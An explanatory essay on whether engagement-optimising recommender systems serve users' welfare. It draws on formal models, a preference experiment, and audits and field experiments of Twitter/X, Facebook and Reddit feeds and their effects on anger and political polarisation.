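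### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a web service to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The host refills the bowl, but the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. The researchers assume that the service, like the host, means well, and they examine what goes wrong when it tries to make people happy but can measure only how much they consume.

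In their model, a user has two selves and watches a series of items, such as videos. The reflective self gets an average value v from each video while it is interested, and nothing from any video after it loses interest. After each video, it stays interested with probability q. Watching also means giving up W, the value of doing something else.

The impulsive self only reacts to the video that has just ended. With probability p it starts the next one automatically, whatever the reflective self wants. The reflective self can leave only when the impulsive self does not react. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The averages for a session are

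videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, 1/(1 − q) is the number of videos the user wants to watch, and p/(1 − p) is the number watched after that. The user loses W on each extra video and gains nothing from it.

Suppose a cookery service can offer either full lessons or short clips, with W = 1. For the lessons, v = 1.2, q = 0.8 and p = 0. For the clips, v = 2, q = 0.5 and p = 0.75.

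| | Lessons | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Videos the user wants | 5 | 2 |
| Extra videos | 0 | 3 |
| Videos watched | 5 | 5 |
| Net value | 5 × 0.2 = +1 | 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1 |

A service records five videos per session whether a user watches lessons that leave them better off or clips that leave them worse off, so it can't use session length to distinguish the two.

Strictly speaking, this example works only if the user underestimates the pull of the clips. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self knows how sessions turn out on average, so a user who expected to lose by visiting would stay away and the clips would get no use. But a user who believed that p was 0.5 would expect a net value of +1 and keep coming. The difference is smaller for a user who judges correctly, but it remains. If each clip were worth 2.6, that user would visit, watch five videos and gain 0.2, a fifth of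 what the lessons give.

### What happens when the service increases use

A service that takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users will look for content that lengthens them. This can work if the engineers find better videos, so that v and q rise while p stays at zero, because users then watch more and gain more.

If the engineers increase only the moreishness, p, sessions also get longer. Take v = 3, q = 0.5 and W = 1. With p = 0, the user watches two videos and gains 4. With p = 0.5, the user watches three and gains 3, and with p = 0.75, the user watches five and gains 1. At p = 0.8, the user watches six and gains nothing. Above that, the user stops visiting, so use triples and then drops straight to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the setting with the most use always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

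More often, presumably, content that is hard to stop watching is also more enjoyable. If the value of a video in this example were 3 + p, some moreishness would be good for the user. Net value would peak at 4.17 when p is about 0.29, and use would peak when p is about 0.85, where net value is again zero. Engagement would be a good guide to net value until p reached about 0.29, then become a bad one.

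Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the content a user consumes most is not the best for them, it must differ from the best content in one of two ways. Either it is more moreish, or each item is less valuable and the user takes longer to be satisfied. The second can happen even when the user is not impulsive, as in the search for an oven temperature. Suppose the time spent on each video is worth 1 to the user. One short video that answers the question might be worth 6, for a net value of 5. A series that takes five videos to reach the answer might be worth 1.4 per video, for a net value of only 2, but the user watches five times as many videos.

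The number of thumbnails a service shows also affects whether the impulsive or the reflective self chooses. If each thumbnail independently has a 20 per cent chance of catching the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does so is 49 per cent with three thumbnails and 74 per cent with six. A longer list therefore gives the reflective self more options but makes it less likely to be the one choosing. In the model, a service that maximises use tends to offer more options than would be best for the user. It can also offer too few, because users who fear getting drawn in may leave sooner when the list is long.

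A service can look for signs of moreishness by asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. In the model, once sessions pass a certain length, satisfaction rises with length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater than q. The service can also suggest a break, which gives the reflective self a chance to leave. Most people who still want the lessons will carry on, while many people watching the clips will leave. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are another warning sign, though a habit that people regret but keep up would not reduce the number of visitors.

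### Popular and niche content

Engagement can be a poor measure of what users want even when they have no trouble stopping. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) models a service where most users prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content. The service starts with no information about who prefers what and learns from users' choices. The paper's theoretical and numerical results show that maximising engagement can greatly reduce the value users get.

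In a simplified example, a streaming service has room for two programmes on a page. Of every 100 new users, 80 get a value of 3 from watching a popular programme and never watch niche ones. The other 20 get 1 from a popular programme and 10 from a niche one. On a given evening, each programme of a kind the user is willing to watch has an 80 per cent chance of suiting them, and they watch one if any on the page does.

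If the page has two popular programmes, 96 of the 100 users find something to watch. If it has one popular and one niche programme, about 83 do, because the majority have only one chance of finding something. A service that counts views will therefore show everyone two popular programmes. The 20 niche users will watch them too, so there will be no sign of a problem in the log.

Suppose the service accepts the mixed page for one evening and that this is enough to tell the groups apart. From then on it shows each group two programmes of the kind it prefers, and 96 users watch every evening. Over 100 evenings the service loses about 13 views out of 9,600, or 0.13 per cent, but the total value to users is 69 per cent higher.

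*The Fault in Our Recommendations* proposes a policy that starts with a mix of popular and niche items, so that people with unusual tastes can reveal them. The policy doesn't need to measure how much users value what they watch. It reduces engagement at first, but users continue to benefit. For a service that values future results nearly as much as present ones, the policy comes close to the best possible result on both engagement and value to users.

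Exploration methods that aim for more clicks, such as Thompson sampling, might not find this policy, because in this example the niche users watch just as often once the service has identified them. Exploring is worthwhile because these users then get more out of what they watch, which clicks do not measure.

Unreliable evidence can also disadvantage people with minority tastes. Suppose the service's signal of each user's taste is wrong 30 per cent of the time for both groups. It will mark 14 of the 20 niche users as niche, but also 24 of the 80 majority users. Most users marked as niche therefore prefer popular programmes, so a service that follows the more likely taste will show those programmes to everyone. Haupt (2025) finds that when the noise is symmetric, recommendations become more concentrated and consumer welfare becomes more unequal. Other kinds of noise can increase or decrease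 concentration.

Real services often identify people's tastes. In a randomised experiment on the music service Spotify, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) found that more personalised recommendations increased engagement. They also made each person's listening less varied and more different from other people's. A service that maximises engagement therefore need not show everyone the same hits. The model applies most directly to new users, and to tastes that a user has never had the chance to show.

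### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A more exact version for recommendation systems treats an item's engagement score as its value to the user plus an error, which is everything else that raises or lowers engagement. A service that picks the item with the highest score will tend to pick one with both a high value and a large positive error. The more strongly it selects for high scores, the larger the error is likely to be.

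Suppose value and error are independent and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 1,000 items by engagement will score about 4.6 on average, half from value and half from error. The user therefore gets a value of about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the service could select on value directly. Selecting on engagement is still much better than picking at random, which would give an average value of 0.

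The result can be worse if errors are rare but very large. Suppose value follows the same bell curve and most videos have no error, but one in a thousand has a misleading title that adds 10 to its score without benefiting the viewer.

| Videos to choose from | Chance that a misleading video wins | Average value of the winner | Average value if the service could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
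| 100 | 10% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.5 | 3.9 |

With 100 videos, engagement is nearly as good a guide as value itself. With 1,000, the user is worse off than with 100, even though more good videos are available. The correlation between score and value is the same in every row, so a proxy that predicts satisfaction well on ordinary items can still be unsafe. To establish that a proxy is safe, a service has to check the items that the proxy ranks highest.

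A service that searches billions of videos and tests thousands of changes a year selects very strongly. It can reduce the problem of misleading titles by finding and penalising them, as Facebook did with clickbait. But the example also leaves out how video makers react. They have a reason to write more misleading titles once they see that these do well.

### An experiment with actual and ideal preferences

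Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built one recommender for what people actually wanted to read and another for what they ideally wanted to read. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they actually wanted to read it and how much they would ideally want to, and said how likely they were to read it now or save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict both ratings for ten of the articles from a person's read-now and save-for-later answers on the other 42.

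In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants answered the same questions about the 42 articles, and the models predicted their ratings of the remaining ten. The researchers then randomly assigned each person the article with the highest predicted actual rating, the one with the highest predicted ideal rating, or a random one. Both personalised recommendations did better than the random one on every measure.

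The two models chose the same article for some people, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they chose different ones. The table shows average answers on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

| | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Liked reading it | 4.12 | 3.77 |
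| Found the recommendation helpful | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The version fitted to actual preferences got more clicks, and people also enjoyed and liked its articles more. This is evidence against the idea that engagement-based recommendations simply trick people into reading things they dislike. That version was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal, while the version fitted to ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips. People enjoyed articles like the scandal more but thought articles like the finance tips did them more good.

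The researchers' choice of articles favoured the ideal version. They picked the ten partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them were far apart. When they simulated the recommendations for people in the training study, the ideal version's article scored 14.8 points higher than the other version's on ideal preference and only 4.4 points lower on actual preference. With different articles, serving people's ideals might reduce enjoyment more and bring less benefit.

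The experiment also measured "actual" preferences by asking people about them, so it did not compare ideals with a real click log. Everyone had to read the recommended article whether or not they had chosen it, although their choice did not alter any of the differences in the table. The gap in willingness to use the service again was small, and people answered after a single article, so it is weak evidence that a service built this way would keep its users for months.

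### Reasons to distrust what people say

Asking people what they would "ideally" want encourages respectable answers. People may say they want financial advice because they would like to be someone who reads it, and 60 per cent of those who got the ideal recommendation did not choose to read the article. The answer may also depend on when people are asked. Someone who saved a documentary on Sunday might give a different answer on Thursday night, and it isn't obvious which answer the service should act on.

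*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that people asked for their preferences may also misrepresent them to get better recommendations. Someone who wants a little more news might claim to want only news. That doesn't make clicks more trustworthy, since participants in the music-player experiment also changed what they clicked to get better recommendations.

A stronger objection is that overriding people's choices for their own good is paternalistic. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones, so in their model that self is right by definition. But real people's plans can be too strict. Someone who plans to watch documentaries every evening may be better off impulsively choosing an action film when tired.

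*Beyond Revealed Preference*, a paper in welfare economics, offers a criterion that never overrules a choice. Roughly, it ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the other when the first is available. Someone who always picks a documentary over a quiz show prefers the documentary by this test. If they sometimes pick the documentary over an action film and sometimes the reverse, the criterion does not rank those two. This avoids paternalism but gives no guidance when people's choices are inconsistent.

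A feed has to put something first, and any ranking rule will favour some preferences over others. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* similarly argues that designers can't avoid making value judgements by letting users vote on how a system should work, because they would still have to choose what people vote on.

One compromise is for the service to make no recommendation, or a more cautious one, when a recommendation might leave the user worse off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) proposes this for suggestions such as where to go. A video service could do something similar by turning off autoplay late at night and showing the user's saved list. The user could still watch an action film, but would have to choose it.

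Khambatta and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by pointing out that their system learns each person's own ideals, so no official or engineer has to decide what is good for everyone. That is an advantage, but the answer is weaker if the feed helped to form those ideals. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who we are as well as what we do. Someone who has watched fitness videos for a year may sincerely say that they ideally want more of them.

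### Does satisfying preferences justify recommendations?

Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, call the usual justification for recommender systems "severely undertheorized and defective". Researchers commonly describe these systems as estimating what users prefer and then recommending items that are good for them. Khosrowi and Beck argue that this assumes people are better off when they get what they prefer, and that most of the research has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related.

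*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (2024), which models competition between content producers, defines a user's utility as expected engagement. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it makes engagement good for users by definition. Even a furious reply counts as a benefit, and the model cannot represent engagement that leaves a user worse off.

*Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems* (2022) is a partial exception to the complaint that researchers have no theory. It proposes replacing systems that maximise clicks with ones that maximise welfare, using prices and a standard economic theory of choice. Prices help because they show how much people will pay for an item. If someone buys a book at £8 but not at £12, it was probably worth between £8 and £12 to them when they chose. But the theory is open to the objection that it is wrong, because such a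 system still infers welfare from choices and would count a purchase that the buyer regrets as a gain.

The usual justification for optimising engagement works only if behaviour shows what people prefer, those preferences are the ones that matter for their welfare, and satisfying them makes people better off. Better measurement can help with the first condition, for example by correcting for an item's place on the page, but not with the second. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, people were more likely to choose the articles that left them feeling less well off. Even perfect knowledge of preferences would not guarantee the third condition, because a system might change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy, as happened with simulated users in work by Carroll and colleagues. That change would count as an improvement if the system were judged only by how well it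 satisfied preferences.

Recommendations can still do people good. Articles chosen to fit people's preferences, whether actual or ideal, made them feel better off than random articles did, and choosing them did not require a complete theory of welfare. Any plausible theory would also favour giving the sourdough baker the right oven temperature. Khosrowi and Beck's argument is stronger against a company that cites a further rise in engagement as evidence that its users are better off.

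Kleinberg and colleagues work out when such a claim would be justified. Suppose p is never more than α, and the average value of an item is always within β of some number v₀. If W is 1, a service that maximises use then costs the user at most

2β × T + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

compared with the best it could offer, where T is the number of items the user would watch under that best offer. With α and β both 0.1, v₀ = 2 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2 out of a possible net value of roughly 5. With α and β both 0.01, it is at most 0.12. So maximising engagement is nearly as good for users as maximising their welfare if little of the content is hard to stop watching and all of it is about equally worthwhile. A large video service could hardly assume that its whole catalogue meets the second condition, but a service that offers only language lessons of a similar standard might come close.

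## What audits and field experiments have measured

Researchers mostly use two designs to measure whether a real feed comes close to those conditions. In an audit, they collect the posts a service shows people and compare them with another selection, such as the latest posts from the accounts those people follow. In a field experiment, they randomly assign people to different feeds and compare what the groups later do or think.

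An audit can show that a ranked feed contains more angry posts than a chronological one, but not that reading it for a month makes people angrier. A field experiment can show that effect, at least for the people who took part. But the two feeds differ in many ways at once, so an experiment that swaps one for the other doesn't show which difference caused the effect.

### Amplification and its baselines

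Audits usually report amplification, which compares how common some kind of content is in the ranked feed and in a baseline:

amplification = (share in the ranked feed / share in the baseline) − 1

Suppose the accounts a user follows posted 1,000 times today, and 100 of those posts were angry, giving a baseline of 10 per cent. The ranked feed shows the user 30 posts from followed accounts, four of them angry, and 20 from strangers, six of them angry. Angry posts make up 10 of the 50, or 20 per cent, which is double the baseline, so the amplification is 100 per cent. If we count only posts from followed accounts, the angry share is 4/30, or 13 per cent, and the amplification is 33 per cent. Both figures are correct, but the second leaves out the posts the algorithm chose from strangers.

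The usual baseline is a reverse-chronological feed, because researchers can reconstruct it and it holds constant whom the user follows. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, point out that the algorithm has influenced this baseline too. People follow accounts they found through the ranked feed, and those who post may have learned to write the kind of post it promotes. A comparison made at one moment can miss both effects.

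Percentage increases are also easier to interpret alongside the underlying shares. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the two feeds X offered users in 2023. After adjusting for differences between users, conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points (about 20 per cent) more common in the algorithmic feed than in the other, and liberal posts were 1.0 point (3 per cent) more common. X therefore amplified conservative posts much more, but liberal posts still made up 33 per cent of the algorithmic feed, compared with 17 per cent for conservative posts.

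### What the ranked feeds contained

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the emotions its author expressed and their own emotions, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. For political tweets, they also answered questions about the two political sides.

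The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the engagement-based feed and the chronological one. The out-group is the political side the reader does not belong to.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | – | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the out-group | – | −0.17 |
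| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an average 0.75 standard deviations higher exceeds about 77 per cent of the scores in the chronological feed. The effects on what people wanted were much smaller. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall but liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, so they presumably preferred its choices on other subjects.

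The engagement-based feed left readers happier, by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, since companies test their algorithms for retention and people should return to what makes them feel good. The researchers tested 26 outcomes, and every significant result remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The results were similar when GPT-4, instead of the readers, judged the content of the tweets.

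The audit recorded people's reactions to tweets they read one by one for a survey, and normal scrolling may affect people differently. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Later in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues also found that posts in X's algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in its chronological feed. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed but only 11 per cent in the algorithmic one, which had a larger share of posts from political activists and entertainment accounts.

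In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023) examined whether ranking shows people more posts from their own political side, looking only at accounts that participants already followed. For 51 people on the far left, Twitter amplified posts from far-left accounts by 21.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.0 to 42.6). Their estimate for posts from right-leaning accounts was −11.2 per cent, but the interval ran from −32.8 to +12.4, so it is unclear whether Twitter demoted those posts.

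An algorithm can favour the user's own side and still tilt towards one party overall. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* notes that Huszár and colleagues found Twitter amplified Republican members of Congress more than Democratic ones. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats, and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents. Democrats still saw very little conservative content, and X promoted activists from each user's own side more strongly.

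### Feeds built from what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each person, they scored the twenty or so tweets in the survey 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The new feed contained the ten tweets with the highest scores, with ties broken at random.

This feed, which reflected readers' own choices, was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds.

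The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A larger pool might have included civil posts from the other side that people would have been glad to read.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, found more interest in opposing views. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 and asked each to arrange a news feed from 15 Facebook posts. The participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as a feed ranked by the posts' total engagement did. Their feeds were less similar to the engagement-ranked feed than randomly ordered feeds were.

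But each participant picked an imaginary user, such as a young conservative, and designed an ideal feed for that person rather than for themselves. People may think a stranger ought to read both sides without wanting to do so themselves. The posts also came from a deliberately balanced set, and the engagement ranking was the same for everyone, unlike a real service's feed.

Kim and colleagues also excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so their results cannot show how common a mismatch is. To identify mismatches, they gave people one minute with a mock feed and then ten coins to divide among eight similar posts. Anyone who engaged with a low-quality post but gave that kind of post at most one coin counted as having a mismatch. This is a loose test, because a person who spreads ten coins evenly over eight posts gives most of them one coin.

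### Users' values and the values in their feeds

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their general values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, rather than their reactions to individual tweets. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each of 19 values from a standard psychological list. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

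The researchers compared these results with users' own values using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. On average, users' values had a correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.150 with the values that X amplified.

These relationships are weak. If we pick two of the values at random, the one the user holds more strongly will be more common in posts from followed accounts roughly 60 per cent of the time, and more amplified roughly 45 per cent of the time. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. X tended to amplify posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society, and to demote posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for nature.

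The next table shows the average correlation with users' values for each party. The first row describes the algorithm, and the others describe what users did with the posts they saw.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

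When the researchers repeated the study, the correlation for amplified values was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The evidence that X works against its users' values is therefore consistent for Democrats but not for Republicans, whose correlation was close to zero and had changed sign. The estimates come from regressions that pool posts from many users, so they are better evidence about groups than about any one person's feed.

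Likes and reposts matched users' values well, but replies did not. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, and that these replies lead X to show them similar posts, which draw more replies. The weights Twitter published in 2023 made a reply worth 27 likes, which would strengthen such a loop. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but if everything else had been a like, they would still have carried about two thirds of the total weight (0.068 × 27 = 1.84, against 0.93 for the likes).

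The evidence for this explanation is thin. The engagement data with value ratings consist of 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of these were replies, the reply figures are based on about 65 replies. The researchers did not test whether replies cause X to amplify similar posts, and say this needs testing. They also found that the most popular posts across the platform expressed values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats'. An algorithm that favoured popular posts could therefore produce a party difference even if individual replies had no influence.

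*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), overstates the result when it reports that people engage more with posts they oppose than with posts they agree with. More than nine tenths of the engagement consisted of likes and reposts, which tended to match users' values. Only Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that conflicted with their values, and the conflict was slight.

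### Switching a ranked feed off and on

The audits do not establish whether any of this changes people. During the 2020 American election campaign, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta on an experiment that moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. The study had about 23,000 participants on Facebook. People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. Up to three months later, there was no detectable change in their political attitudes or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other).

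After *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* appeared in 2023, critics objected to the ranked feed it had used for comparison. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a letter to Science from five social scientists. They pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed Facebook's algorithm after the election to reduce the spread of misinformation about voter fraud, and that the study did not account for this. Meta made 63 such emergency changes during the experiment. Guess (2024) published a correction to the paper in December.

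Guess and colleagues assigned people at random, so the comparison was still fair for the feeds people actually had. But for part of the period the ranked feed contained less untrustworthy content than usual, so the finding that it contained less than the feed it was compared with may not hold at other times. The result on attitudes also applies to that unusual feed, so we can't tell from it how the normal algorithm would have affected attitudes.

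Everyone in the experiment had already used the ranked feed, so the study could test only the effect of switching that feed off. Gauthier and colleagues could test the effect of switching a ranked feed on as well as off, because about a quarter of the active X users in their 2023 sample preferred the chronological feed. They paid people to spend seven weeks that summer on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85 per cent said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

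Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on current issues. For instance, 25.2 per cent of those assigned to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. Partisanship, affective polarisation and wellbeing did not change significantly.

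People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no detectable change in political attitudes. Their score on an index of those attitudes moved by 0.017 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04. It would have fallen by 0.12 if switching the algorithm off had simply reversed the effect of switching it on. A small sample does not explain the result, because this group was three times as large as the group that switched the other way.

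Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. For example, a user of the chronological feed who follows ten political activists might discover and follow five more during seven weeks on the algorithmic feed. After switching back, the user would see posts from all 15 in the chronological feed. Someone who has used the algorithmic feed for years already follows such accounts and still follows them after turning it off.

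The data fit this explanation. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those moved to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. The researchers also examined what each person's chronological feed would have contained. After seven weeks with the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9.0 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5). People who had turned the algorithm off kept following the accounts they followed before.

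However, nobody in the experiment moved onto the algorithmic feed and then off it again, so its lasting effect on attitudes is an inference from two groups that differed from the start. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such characteristics did not change the results, but these people may also have reacted differently because of a trait the researchers did not measure, such as a stronger wish for control.

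This would also explain why, in earlier experiments, people who stopped using Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarised, while people who only changed the order of their feed in 2020 did not. Leaving Facebook removes both the ranking and the accounts a person follows.

### Moving particular kinds of post

A third kind of experiment keeps the platform's ranked feed and changes only part of it. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment of this kind on X with 1,256 people, run without X's cooperation. The researchers used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures. They moved these posts down the feed for some participants and increased exposure to them for others. Their guide *Reranking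 Social Media Feeds* (2024) describes the method, in which a browser extension captures the posts that the platform sends, reorders them and displays the result.

People felt warmer towards the other party when they saw fewer hostile posts and colder when they saw more. Seeing more also immediately increased sadness and anger. Because the experiment changed only the amount of this content, it gives more direct evidence that hostile posts affect people than swapping whole feeds does. Milli and colleagues note that moving the posts down did not reduce liking and sharing.

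In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to several months and to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. They tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people between September 2024 and February 2025, and had chosen three of the rankings through a competition among researchers. The first ranking moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning. The second did the same and also moved down insults and moral outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that went against stereotypes of the parties, and the fourth replaced them with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 sources across the political spectrum.

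The researchers measured affective polarisation partly with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Across the five rankings, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, as they felt a little warmer towards the other party and a little cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-term rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 degrees a year, so the effect would offset two and a half years of that rise. But on the study's full polarisation index, the change was 0.027 standard deviations, which would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th.

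Only the second and fifth rankings had significant effects individually, of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. The estimates for the other three had the same sign, and the experiment was not precise enough to show that any ranking worked better than another. Adding news did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

The result on polarisation is less secure than the size of the experiment suggests. Three of the ten planned main outcomes showed significant effects, including the one on polarisation. If no ranking had any effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5 per cent test would still be 40 per cent. The other two results, on users' experiences and time spent on X, passed a stricter 1 per cent test. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropout differed between the groups.

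Time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X but fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit. The gain on X suggests that ranking a feed for engagement does not always maximise use. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly with two rankings, one that added news and one that challenged stereotypes. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts, which may have displaced posts that people valued. Users can therefore like a ranking less even when it reduces hostility between parties.

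Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on desktop computers. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, including on phones. People who feel less hostile might share less hostile content, and politicians and journalists might write differently to suit the new ranking. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### Why the results differ

The field experiments seem to disagree about whether feed algorithms affect politics, but they changed different things and measured different outcomes.

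| Experiment | Platform | Change | Length | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Ranked to chronological | Up to 3 months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Ranked to chronological, and the reverse | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | More or less partisan hostility | 10 days | Moved by about 2 degrees |
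| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | Five new rankings | Up to 6 months | Fell by about 1.5 degrees |

The first two experiments gave consistent results on polarisation, and both found that turning a ranked feed off did not change political attitudes. The conservative shift on X came from turning the algorithm on, which Guess and colleagues could not test. That shift was in views on current issues, which may be easier to change than people's feelings about a party they have supported for years.

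The experiments in the lower two rows found an effect on polarisation and those in the upper two did not, partly because they tested different alternative feeds. A chronological feed is not designed to reduce hostility. It contained more political posts on Facebook, and more news and fewer activists on X. The effects of these changes could have offset one another. The reranking experiments targeted hostile or constructive posts directly. Hostility could therefore affect polarisation even though the chronological feed experiments found no effect.

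The effects are also so small that one experiment can miss an effect that another detects. When Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on, their combined measure of partisanship and polarisation changed by −0.004 standard deviations. Their figures imply a margin of error of about 0.035, so their result does not rule out an effect as small as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found.

The results also depend on the platform and the period. Facebook's algorithm included emergency measures in late 2020, while X in 2023 had a new owner and promoted conservative posts. X has changed its ranking several times since, so the results from 2023 and 2024 apply to earlier versions. Gauthier and colleagues warn that an algorithm that amplified both political sides might have had different effects.

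The length of a study affects what it can measure. In the audit by Milli and colleagues, readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side immediately after reading a tweet. In the experiments, general attitudes measured months later moved much less. We can't tell whether the first reactions faded, because the researchers asked different people different questions.

Comparisons between individuals would miss some effects. If everyone switched to a chronological feed, different posts would spread, and the groups that form around politicians and newspapers might change even if each person's opinions stayed the same. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated such a switch with a model fitted to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. In the model,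 users spread their attention over more sources and the audiences of different sources overlapped more, while retweets fell modestly. The researchers also designed a ranking change that increased engagement, but it brought only about a tenth of the chronological feed's gains in source diversity and audience overlap.

The simulation suggests how there could be a collective effect despite the null results for individuals. But the data recorded what people retweeted, so the model had to estimate what they saw. It also treated the posts of politicians and newspapers as fixed, so it could not show how a different ranking would affect what they write.

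## Training on surveys, user controls and stated values

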